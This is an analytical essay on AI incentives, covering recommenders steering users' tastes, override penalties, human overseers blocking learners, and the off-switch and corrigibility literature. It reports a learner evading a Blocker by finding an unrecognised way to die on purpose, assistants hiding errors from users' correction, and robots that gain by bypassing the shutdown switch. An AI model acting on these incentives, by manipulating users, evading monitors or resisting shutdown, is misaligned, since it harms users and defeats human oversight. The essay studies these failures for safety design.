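Researchers can use causal influence diagrams to look for such incentives before training a system. Each diagram has nodes for the system's decision, the utility it maximises and other relevant facts, with arrows from causes to effects. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which exists when influencing a variable is useful to the system as a means to its objective. To check for one, they imagine that the variable responds to a different decision while everything else responds to the actual decision. The incentive exists if this would change the expected utility under every optimal policy.

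A diagram allows a control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and her opinions influence what she clicks, so the diagram allows an incentive to control her opinions. The paper suggests that a more emotional user might be easier to predict, and that posts which stir strong emotions could therefore raise the click rate. It quotes a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that such an algorithm "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

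The test works the same way with prediction loss in place of clicks. There is a path from the assistant's decision to the user's tastes if its forecasts determine which articles she sees, but not if it only records the forecasts and never affects what she sees.

A manipulation penalty leaves that path in place and adds another, from the articles through her tastes to the manipulation score. The system then has one incentive to make her predictable and another to keep the manipulation score low. If the score measures change in her tastes, the second is an incentive to keep them fixed, which can also be harmful. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) prefer a system with no incentive to change preferences to one with an incentive to preserve them, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

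Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing those opinions. The model's predictions must not reflect the effects of earlier posts, so the researchers suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered alone.

The graphical test has limits, most of which Everitt and colleagues state. It shows that an incentive is possible given the arrows, but not how strong it is, so it could not have produced the figure of 0.348 nats. Using the test also requires knowing the arrows. Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for the first. For example, if the assistant still gains from making its user angry, and the articles that anger her also change her opinions,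 training may favour the same articles as before.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than by chance, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the learner actually does so. A recommender that trains only on the current click may never learn to drive away unpredictable users, even though doing so would improve its performance, so the incentive is present but stays hidden.

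They built two very small tests in which a learner can improve its results by changing its own future data. In the first, the learner guesses two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other is not random at the next step. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes later guesses easier.

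The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, which gives future rewards no weight, so the learner should have defected.

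Ordinary learners passed both tests by ignoring the future benefit. But large populations often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%. Although each learner was still short-sighted, selection favoured those whose past behaviour had made their present task easier.

Some failures appeared even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time horizon can't fully explain them. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, and therefore does well now. To test this, they ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with a discount factor of 0 and no population of learners. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs,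 so a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

Their third experiment simulated a news recommender. The users were designed to become more interested in whatever topic it showed them, and to use the service less if they disliked its choices. The recommender became accurate sooner with population-based training than with ordinary training, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training changed users' interests more than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, it changed them less, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

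Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the experiment can't show that real readers drift. But it shows that a training procedure can increase the drift while the loss function stays the same, so auditors who examine only the objective could miss the increase. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version scores best in live use runs a similar selection process, though with far fewer versions and more human judgement.

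### Removing the incentive

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners among copies of the environment. A learner that made its users more predictable would move on before it could benefit, and a competing learner would get the easier task. In the two small tests, this context swapping brought bad behaviour close to its level under ordinary training, with some exceptions, but it did not work well in the simulated recommender.

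Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change the objective instead. They use "delicate" for any part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their method scores an action only by effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To do this, it calculates the reward as if that part had followed a baseline, the course it would have taken without the system's influence.

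A small example shows how this differs from a penalty. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. A penalty above 9 would prevent this, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that a penalty works in a case this simple. The path-specific agent needs no penalty. It evaluates every plan as if the person were still blocking the short way, so pushing doesn't increase the reward it expects, and it takes the long way.

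If the person falls in by accident, the agent does take the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the agent adapts to events without causing them for its own benefit. (Nothing in its objective tells it to help the person out.)

The news assistant could use the same kind of scoring, with the user's tastes as the delicate part. If it shifted her probability of picking politics to 0.9 and forecast 0.9, the objective would still score that forecast against a probability of 0.6. The loss would be 0.984 nats, so the steering that had been worth 0.348 nats would be worth nothing, and no one would have to find a λm large enough to outweigh it.

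Designers have to choose a baseline, and Farquhar and colleagues list three options: hold the user's tastes where they are now, apply a rule for how tastes normally drift, or simulate how they would develop under a trusted policy. They regard the last as the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the user. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify the effects that the method needs, so designers must either add assumptions or work in a simulator where they can set tastes directly. Designers must also make an ethical judgement about which parts of a person are delicate.

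Short-sighted training does not require this modelling, because the learner gets no reward now for making a user more predictable next month. But the prisoner's dilemma test shows that short-sightedness is harder to achieve than it looks, and in the clickbait model of Carroll and colleagues, some harmful influence is rewarded immediately.

### Influence without an incentive

A system with no incentive to change its users would still affect them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the simulated recommender from Krueger and colleagues, with 100 random seeds. All three baselines slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users always grew fonder of what they saw. An accurate recommender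 speeds up the drift by showing people the same topics more often, whether or not it benefits from the change.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to be harmed by actions that don't aim at it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many sides. This is a hypothesis, and they also give a counterexample. If the articles that most interest a user, given her present views, would also radicalise her, a recommender that simply serves her interests will radicalise her.

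Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy may push a variable in the same direction as a side effect, even when there is no control incentive on that variable. A side effect may be just as bad for the user as a change the system has an incentive to make, but removing incentives does not prevent it. A penalty on the measured change applies to both kinds of change, provided that the measure captures them. This is an argument for penalties, despite their other weaknesses.

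It is also a mistake to infer behaviour from an incentive. A system may have a reason to steer its users and still fail to do it, because the effects are too hard to learn or because improving its forecasts raises its reward more. The 0.348 nats are a potential gain, and the example doesn't show how hard it would be to move a real person from 0.6 to 0.9, or how much accuracy the assistant would lose in the process. Similarly, language models trained on user ratings could get higher ratings by changing what pleases people, but that possibility doesn't show that they do so.

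### Evidence from real products

There is little direct evidence that deployed systems make their users more predictable. The most relevant recent experiment comes from Netflix, where recommendations account for about 80% of viewing hours. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups within a sample of about 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received every improvement as Netflix released it.

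The improvements raised total viewing and the share of it that came from recommendations. They also moved viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. Aridor and colleagues attribute this to better learning, because the newer algorithms could recognise a good match from less data. Their model assumes that people's tastes stay fixed, and sixty days may be too short for tastes to change much anyway. But more viewing could also have come from recommendations if the improvements had made subscribers easier to predict. The experiment did not measure predictability, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Both groups also had a modern recommender, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of having one at all. All of the experiment's authors worked at Netflix.

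Simulations give more worrying evidence, but it is less reliable because the users are simulated. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), all but one of the recommenders led individual users to explore more while making consumption less diverse overall. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which followed the feedback loop over time using data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm, found that each user's consumption became steadily less diverse, even where strong recommendations had broadened it at first. Narrower consumption is usually easier to predict, so one would expect this pattern if the loop made users more predictable, but one would also expect it if the narrowing were a side effect.

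Researchers can measure how predictable people are separately from how good any one recommender is. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes methods that estimate the best accuracy any predictor could reach from the entropy of people's records, which measures how variable their choices are. The 0.673 nats in the example are a minimum of the same kind. A platform could estimate this limit for users with a frozen recommender and for everyone else, and check whether the two estimates diverge over time. A difference might still come from the menu, since people can look more predictable just because the system offers them less variety.

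## What if the system pays for overriding its user?

A system's overrides of its user are easier to count than any other behaviour a designer might penalise, and the effect of penalising them is easy to work out, at least in theory.

Suppose each override costs λ. The system expects some total value if it lets the user's choice stand, and some other value if it substitutes its own. It does better by overriding only when

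expected value of its own choice − expected value of the user's choice > λ

For example, a driving assistant might be able to overrule the driver and measure everything in minutes lost. The table lists three situations and the number of minutes the assistant expects an override to save in each.

| Situation | Expected saving | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver turns into a slightly slower street | 2 | Overrides | Holds back | Holds back |
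| Driver is about to miss a motorway exit | 15 | Overrides | Overrides | Holds back |
| Driver is about to pull out in front of a lorry | 1,000 | Overrides | Overrides | Overrides |

The last figure comes from a 1% chance of a crash, which the designers score as 100,000 minutes. A λ of 5 means they would rather let the driver lose five minutes than overrule her once. None of these penalties stops the assistant from preventing the crash, and few drivers would want a penalty that did.

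The rule compares values as the main objective measures them. The news assistant gains by swapping an article whenever the swap improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, whether or not its user would rather read the replacement. If she tapped a link to a scam, prediction loss alone would give the assistant no reason to intervene.

The expected values also have to include later penalties. If λ is 5, one early steering correction that makes three later ones unnecessary reduces the total penalty by the equivalent of 10 minutes, so it can be worthwhile even if it saves no time. But if the designers apply the penalty at every step, a rescue that takes 50 steps incurs a penalty of 50λ.

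A threshold of this kind can also come from real costs. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models a person and a machine who share one objective and both incur a cost, for example in attention, each time control is transferred. When the person is in control, the best policy hands over to the machine only if this lowers the expected future cost by at least their combined switching costs. Both must also agree to the handover, which a plain override penalty does not require.

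When a system blends its commands with the user's, a designer can penalise it according to how much it helps. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) subtracts 1.5γ² from the reward, where γ is the level of assistance. If each unit of assistance adds g to the reward, then gγ − 1.5γ² is highest at γ = g/3, so a weak reason to help produces a little help instead of none. Removing this penalty led to too much assistance and worse final performance. A perfect optimiser scored only on the task would do at least as well without the penalty, so the unpenalised system had probably learned to help in the wrong places.

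### Copilots for simulated pilots

Tan and colleagues demonstrate the threshold in a gridworld, a small map of squares. A simulated player walks towards a goal worth 10 points and loses 10 points for each water square it enters. Every move goes as intended 80% of the time and otherwise veers sideways or fails. The player follows a fixed and rather poor set of directions, one for each square, and an assistant can replace any move but takes a penalty for doing so. The researchers trained six assistants, one each with penalties of 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.

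At the high penalties, the assistant stepped in only where the player was about to walk into the water. As the penalty fell, it intervened in more squares and began guiding the player to the goal. This follows from the rule, since a step towards water has an expected loss of about 8, well above even the highest penalty, whereas a better route to the goal is often worth much less. With no penalty, the assistant intervenes for any improvement.

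The larger tests used the two video games. In *Lunar Lander*, the copilots assisted four simulated pilots: one did nothing, one repeated its last action 80% of the time, one acted at random 25% of the time, and one only steered towards the landing pad. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the only simulated player made random errors. For each setting, Tan and colleagues trained ten copilots and tested each over 100 episodes. Higher penalties generally led to fewer takeovers and lower scores. In *Mario*, the penalised copilot came close to the best score while overriding 21% of the player's actions.

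The copilots also tended to intervene at sensible moments. In Lunar Lander with a penalty of 2, they took over more often when the craft was falling fast or tilting steeply. An older method, which keeps the pilot's action if its estimated value is close enough to that of the best available action, usually needed more takeovers to reach the same score.

Tan and colleagues also tried a budget, which capped the number of takeovers per episode. Once the copilot reached the cap, the pilot's action always stood. The budget did very badly with the pilot that kept repeating itself, because that pilot's games lasted longer and needed more corrections. With the other pilots, it roughly matched the older method but did worse than the penalty. However, the budget guarantees that no episode exceeds the limit.

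In a third variant, the penalty adjusted automatically towards a target rate of takeovers. These copilots intervened often even with targets of 0%, 10% or 20%, and Tan and colleagues concede that the method doesn't suit a user who wants very little help. They nevertheless describe a target of 10% as a way for users to say that they don't want to lose control more often than that, though their results suggest that the copilot might still exceed the target.

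The gridworld results are good evidence that a penalty can change a policy in the way the theory predicts. The game experiments extend this to neural networks, but the measured results all come from simulated pilots, which don't get annoyed or learn from being corrected. The copilots were also tested with the same pilots they trained with, whereas a product would have users whose habits it had not seen in training.

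### A chess assistant with a cap

In a more recent study, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) limit the share of chess moves that an assistant may override. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict what players of a given rating would do and how their games would end. The assistant overrides a move when the predicted improvement in the result exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes overrides rarer, so each cap on their frequency corresponds to a penalty for each override.

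The researchers compared two ways of choosing the replacement move. Stockfish, a very strong chess program, picked the best move assuming perfect play afterwards. Valuemax picked the move with the best predicted result if a human of that rating played on. These moves can differ because a sacrifice that wins with perfect play may be worthless to a beginner who can't find the next five moves.

In simulations with a single override, Valuemax beat both Stockfish's choice and the human's own move at every rating tested. Its win rate was more than two percentage points higher than Stockfish's for players rated 800, who are near-beginners, and about 0.3 points higher for those rated 2400. With repeated overrides, Valuemax stayed ahead for the 800-rated players even when the assistant could replace half their moves. For the 2400-rated players, it stayed ahead only when the assistant could replace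 up to about 5% of moves. Above that, Stockfish did better, because the more often the assistant moves, the less the rest of the game resembles human play.

Narayanan and colleagues also looked at the positions in which the assistant overrode the player, when it overrode about 5% of moves. For 800-rated players, positions where the opponent's king was exposed were about 19 percentage points more common among the overrides than among the moves it left alone. Beginners may need help to finish an attack that stronger players can finish themselves. At 2400, an exposed king was no longer among the ten features that most distinguished the overrides, and level material and passed pawns (pawns with no opposing pawn in their way) mattered more. The researchers don't claim that these features caused the overrides.

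Twenty players recruited from chess clubs then played 600 games in total. Each game began just after a human-style, Stockfish or Valuemax move, in a position where the model predicted that Valuemax would lead by at least 20 points. Valuemax did significantly better than both alternatives for players rated below 2000. Its advantage over Stockfish was more than 35 points at the lowest level, but it had no advantage at the highest level.

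The experiment supports the choice of replacement move for weaker players, but it did not test the cap. No participant had a move overruled, so the experiment can't show whether players would accept an assistant that overruled one move in twenty. It also shows that a predicted gain can be far from the real one, even in a game with millions of recorded examples.

### Charging for interruptions

An assistant that never overrides its user can still burden them by repeatedly asking for help. The same rule applies if each request carries a penalty, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer is expected to improve the result by more than the penalty.

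Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, trained language models on puzzles with up to 15 turns. In one puzzle, the model had to work out a hidden formula, and could either test inputs itself or submit an answer for a simulated user to check. A model rewarded only for success tended to submit guess after guess.

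A flat charge for every request reduced the demands on the user, but it could also harm performance by discouraging useful exploration. The researchers therefore penalised the agent only for turning to the user twice in a row. They added a penalty for using up its allowance of text on overlong reasoning, and they first trained the model on examples of good planning. They then varied the penalty on repeated requests tenfold in the formula puzzle:

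| Penalty per repeated request | Actions that involved the user | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 24.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.002 | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| 0.005 | 20.6% | 66.7% |

Raising the penalty tenfold reduced requests only modestly, and the system solved somewhat fewer puzzles. Removing both penalties had a much larger effect. The share of actions involving the user rose from 21.5% to 37.6% in this puzzle, and from 29.2% to 87.0% in one about the hidden twist in a story. Because both penalties were removed together, the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from removing the one on repeated requests.

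The training method may explain why the exact size of the penalty mattered so little. It compares several attempts at the same puzzle and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If all the attempts fail, their rewards differ only because of the penalties, and the division can make a small penalty count about as much as a large one. Many of the repeated guesses probably also had almost no value, so even a tiny penalty would have deterred them.

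The simulated users could not get tired of questions, so these figures count requests and don't measure annoyance. In an earlier large experiment with real people, Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found that people made better decisions when an algorithm offered advice only where it was likely to be useful than when it always offered advice.

### When the system misjudges the user

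The threshold applies to the gain the system expects, which may differ from the gain the user gets. Suppose the driver passes her usual exit because she is collecting her daughter from school. The assistant doesn't know this, expects to save her 15 minutes, and overrules her at a λ of 5. A λ of 20 would prevent this, but the assistant would also stay silent when she had missed her exit by mistake.

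Random errors in the assistant's estimates also lead to too many overrides. Suppose that overriding never helps, but the assistant's estimates of the gain are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If it trusts those estimates, it still overrides 16% of the driver's choices when λ is 5. With a standard deviation of 10, it overrides 31%. A well-calibrated assistant would recognise the estimates as noise and never intervene. The overconfident one overrides too often at any penalty, though less often as the penalty rises. A penalty high enough to stop it would also block most of the useful overrides.

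In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examine the same problem for a robot that tries to infer what a person wants from her orders and is not penalized for overriding her. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model of her does better by occasionally disobeying than by always obeying. But a robot whose model leaves out something she cares about obeys less than it should, and she may be better off with one that always obeys.

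In an extreme case, no preference in the robot's model can explain an order. Imagine a heating system that assumes its user either always prefers a warmer room or always prefers a cooler one. If she chooses the middle setting, neither preference would make that choice the best, so the system overrules her every time. A penalty would protect her only if it exceeded the benefit that the system wrongly expects from overruling her.

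Milli and colleagues suggest giving the robot a model with too many features rather than too few, since irrelevant features make it more obedient. A robot that estimates preferences in one common way should almost always follow a person's first order, so they also propose treating a refusal of that order as a warning sign that its model is probably missing something. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that operators should not always accept a machine's refusal, because machines are sometimes wrong.

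McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, replace the penalty with a requirement for more certainty. Their copilot takes over only if its action looks better than the pilot's for every goal the pilot might have. It would leave the driver alone at the exit, because she might be going to the school, but would stop her from pulling out in front of the lorry. Human players in a Lunar Lander experiment preferred this copilot to one that was constantly active, and reported more autonomy with it.

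McMahan and colleagues criticise Tan and colleagues for penalising every intervention equally when only unnecessary ones are a problem. A uniform penalty still allows any override that is valuable enough, which weakens the objection, but it blocks small, welcome corrections and doesn't help when the user's goal is uncertain. The unanimity rule has the opposite weakness, because it permits an override for a trivial gain as long as the gain appears under every goal. It also depends on good estimates of how well each action would turn out. When McMahan and colleagues trained their value estimates without varied starting positions, the estimates were poor in unfamiliar situations, and the copilot was less effective.

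### Influence before the choice

An override count includes only changes made after the user has chosen something. Suppose the news assistant's user opens a particular article on 30% of visits when the list is in random order, and on 60% when that article is at the top. By always putting it first, the assistant changes her choice on about 30 visits in 100. Swapping articles after she chose would add 15 to the penalty for the same result, at a weight of 0.5, but reordering the list adds nothing. Defaults also avoid the penalty, because if an article opens automatically when she does nothing, she has made no choice for the assistant to replace.

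The penalty can therefore cause displacement, in which the penalised behaviour falls while an unpenalised form of the same harm rises. The game and chess experiments could not have detected this because their assistants could only accept or replace an action, and had no control over which actions were on offer. Other assistants do. For example, Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Straitouri and colleagues that narrows a person's options instead of choosing for them. According to the paper's title, this improves people's decisions, so such influence can be welcome, but the override count would be zero whether it helped or not.

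Designers could extend the count by showing a randomly ordered list on a small share of visits and penalising the assistant for how much its own ordering changes what people open. But a helpful ranking also changes what people open, because it is meant to make the articles they want easy to find. Penalising every change would discourage good recommendations along with bad ones, unless the designers could measure which changes were improper.

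## What if the system pays when its user overrides it?

Designers penalise user overrides in the hope that the system will make fewer errors. But users correct only the errors they notice and take the trouble to fix, so the override rate has three factors:

override rate = P(error) × P(user notices) × P(user acts)

Suppose a bookkeeping assistant sorts a small firm's payments into categories, and the owner can correct any entry. The assistant gets 10% of entries wrong, she notices 80% of those errors, and she corrects 90% of the ones she notices. The override rate is 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072. Halving any one of the three factors reduces it by 0.036. For every 1,000 entries, the results are:

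| Change | Errors made | Overrides | Errors left in the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 72 | 28 |
| Half as many errors | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Owner notices half as often | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| Owner acts half as often | 100 | 36 | 64 |

The last three rows have the same penalty, whatever weight it is given, but the books improve in only one of them. Similarly, complaints about a product can fall without the product improving.

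The prediction loss should favour the honest improvement, since making fewer errors reduces it too. But this works only if the designers know which entries are wrong. If they use the owner's corrections as labels, every entry she overlooks counts as correct, and the prediction loss misses the same errors as the penalty.

Which factor falls then depends on which is easiest to change. The assistant may lack the information it needs to make fewer errors, but it could still file doubtful payments under "sundries", where a wrong entry doesn't stand out. If it controls the correction form, it could also ask for a written reason with every correction. An optimiser can find either tactic by trial and error.

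The formula also leaves out needless corrections. If the owner changes 2% of the 900 correct entries, she adds 18 overrides. The assistant could avoid them by explaining its entries better, or by copying her mistakes.

### Penalties and blocking in Atari games

Even a penalty that follows every error may not stop the behaviour. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained learners on three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

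Two of the researchers acted as overseers for the first four and a half hours of training, blocking any move about to cause a catastrophe. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate their decisions and took over from them. The learner received a penalty each time the overseer or the Blocker stopped it. In a comparison setup, the learner began under the same human supervision, but afterwards it received the penalty without having its moves blocked.

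The penalty exceeded the best total score by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so a perfect optimiser would never have incurred it. But in Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so a penalty of 1 could not outweigh a whole game's score.

With no oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The penalty alone brought the total far below that, but the rate of catastrophes did not seem to be heading for zero in any game. With both the penalty and blocking, there were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and deaths in Road Runner fell to 0.0001 per frame, from 0.005 without oversight. Blocking did not hold back learning, and learners with blocking ended with much better scores than those that received only the penalty.

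Saunders and colleagues trace the failure in Pong to forgetting. Once a learner avoids the catastrophe, it stops meeting the penalty, and further training can overwrite what it learned. To test this, they counted how often a blocked learner still attempted a catastrophic move:

| Learner | Attempts per game |
|---|---|
| Still learning, some randomness in its moves | 0.012 |
| Still learning, no randomness | 0.079 |
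| Learning switched off, some randomness | 0.003 |
| Learning switched off, no randomness | 0 |

Removing random moves did not stop the attempts while the network was still learning, so chance can't explain them. Even after the network had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. These networks were small by today's standards, and the figures probably don't apply to larger ones. The underlying difficulty may still apply, because once a penalty works, the system stops producing the examples that taught it to avoid the penalized behavior.

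Road Runner also produced a real case of a learner escaping notice. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earns more points than struggling through the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the learner found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't recognise the danger, presumably because that position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

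Blocking also takes a lot of labour. The Pong overseers needed about 120 examples of catastrophic moves, which came up once in every 166 observations. At 0.8 seconds per observation, collecting them took about four hours. If the learner had already mostly avoided the catastrophe, so that examples came up once in 100,000 observations, the same job would have taken 110 days.

### Takeovers in driving and robotics

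Later researchers kept the human takeover and had to decide how much of it to penalise. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained simulated cars to turn left across traffic and to steer through a congested motorway. A takeover lowered the reward by 10, the same as a crash, but only at its first step, because after that the human is driving and the later situations aren't evidence of bad choices by the car.

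The simulator makes ten decisions a second, so penalizing every step of a three-second takeover would add up to 300, the same as the penalty for 30 crashes.

To make the comparisons fair, Wu and colleagues used a simulated human driver with fixed rules for when to take over. Unlike a real driver, who might grow bored or come to trust the car, the simulated driver couldn't become less likely to notice problems. They report that the takeover penalty and two other components helped, but that replaying the most useful human demonstrations more often contributed most to final performance.

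The robot arm trained by Iavorskaia and colleagues received a far smaller penalty. It lost 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 points for its last three movements before a takeover, or 0.098 in total. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt counted, which capped the penalty at about 0.2 per attempt. Success added 10 points, and failure subtracted 2. Even without the cap, ten takeovers would have subtracted less than one point, so the cap was mainly a precaution. Its drawback is that takeovers after the second add nothing to the penalty.

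The penalty was small, but it seems to have mattered. On an easy peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the takeover penalty, the arm reached 92%, had not settled after 30 minutes, and kept needing help throughout. Without the term that trained it to imitate the operator's corrections, it reached only 20%. The operator's corrections were evidently more informative than the fact that she had taken over.

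This experiment largely avoids the ambiguity of the override rate, because the researchers measured success separately, on 50 fixed starting positions, and it rose as takeovers fell. The arm also had no obvious way to hide a bent peg or a missed hole from the operator watching it. But the researchers tested removing the penalty on only one task, an easy one chosen to keep the robot time manageable. A software assistant that writes its own progress reports also has much more influence than the arm did over what its user notices.

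### Advice that users are right to reject

Fewer overrides can also mean worse decisions, even when nobody hides anything. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021) consider a person who either accepts a system's advice or solves the problem herself. The system's accuracy then matters only when she accepts its advice, because otherwise she uses her own answer.

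For example, a loan officer might accept the system's advice on the 600 applications in 1,000 where it is confident, and decide the other 400 herself, getting 85% of them, or 340, right. Model A is right on 95% of the confident cases and 75% of the rest, or 870 in all. Model B is right on 98% and 68%, or 860 in all. Model A is more accurate on its own, but the officer and model together get 910 applications right with A and 928 with B.

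A penalty on overrides would give B no advantage over A, since she overrides each model 400 times. It would favour a version of A that sounded confident about everything. If she then accepted all of its advice, there would be no overrides, but correct decisions would fall from 910 to 870.

Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximize the expected result of the human-AI team. On real datasets, the most accurate model did not always make the best team. They assumed the user accepts advice whenever doing so has the higher expected value, but real users are less consistent.

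Updates make this harder, because people learn where a system tends to fail. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) shows that a more accurate version can make the team perform worse if it fails in new places. The proposed remedy is another penalty in the training loss, for errors on cases the old version got right.

Suppose the old version was right on 800 of 1,000 cases, and its user has learned to recognize the kinds of case it gets wrong. She checks and corrects those 200 and trusts it on the rest.

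| Version | Correct before checking | Errors she corrects | New errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Most accurate update | 850 | 90 | 60 |
| Update with a penalty on new errors | 835 | 150 | 15 |

The penalty on new errors lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points but leaves 15 wrong answers uncorrected instead of 60. A penalty on overrides would favor the first update instead, because the user makes only 90 corrections with it, compared with 150 with the second. The example exaggerates how well anyone knows a system's weak spots. In the 2019 experiments, though, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on any of three high-stakes classification tasks. Varying the weight of the penalty on new errors let designers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

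### When it pays to leave the switch alone

Theorists have studied the off switch, the extreme form of a user override. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a human decide. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure whether the plan is good for her.

Suppose a robot's plan is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and she knows which. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for her decision is worth 6 on average, because she will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The robot therefore does best by leaving the decision to her, even with no reward for obedience.

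An override penalty can undo this. If the robot loses λo whenever she says no, waiting is worth 6 − 0.4λo. Once λo exceeds 10, the robot does better by acting without asking, so a penalty that designers added to get better plans would give the robot a reason to bypass her.

The result depends on how uncertain the robot is and how reliable the human is. If the robot were sure that the plan was good, acting and waiting would both be worth 10, so it would gain nothing by keeping the switch available. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only when e is below 0.4. For a robot that is 95% sure of its plan, e would have to be below 0.05. An overconfident robot will therefore stop deferring to people who are more reliable than it is.

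Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also recognise that the robot may have sources of information other than the human. Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable*, a single-author preprint, that the robot might then prefer to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and decide for itself. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, cites a more surprising complication from Garber and colleagues, which is that when the human and the system each see only part of the situation, giving the human more information can make the system less likely to wait for her.

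### Compensation for a shutdown

Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates the system for a shutdown and does not rely on uncertainty. If a robot expects to score 10 by continuing and 2 if someone shuts it down, the designers add 8 to its score when it is shut down. Both outcomes are then worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by preventing the shutdown or by hiding the fault that would prompt it. An override penalty instead makes the shutdown even worse for the robot.

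The method assumes the designers can set the compensation exactly. If they added 9, the robot would gain by provoking a shutdown, and if they added 7, it would still gain by avoiding one. Exact indifference is also weak safety, since the robot has no reason to repair a broken switch. Nayebi objects that such techniques remove some incentives to resist shutdown but don't ensure that the system is honest, or that any new systems it creates will accept shutdown too.

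A related approach changes the learning rule so that interruptions do not distort what the system learns. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that this is possible for some learning algorithms. Clark notes that their guarantee depends on the algorithm and holds only in the long run.

### Rewarding the request for approval

Nayebi's own proposal rewards the system for asking, even if the user refuses. His objective has five terms, in descending order of weight: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. On the first term, the system scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or shutting down on its own initiative.

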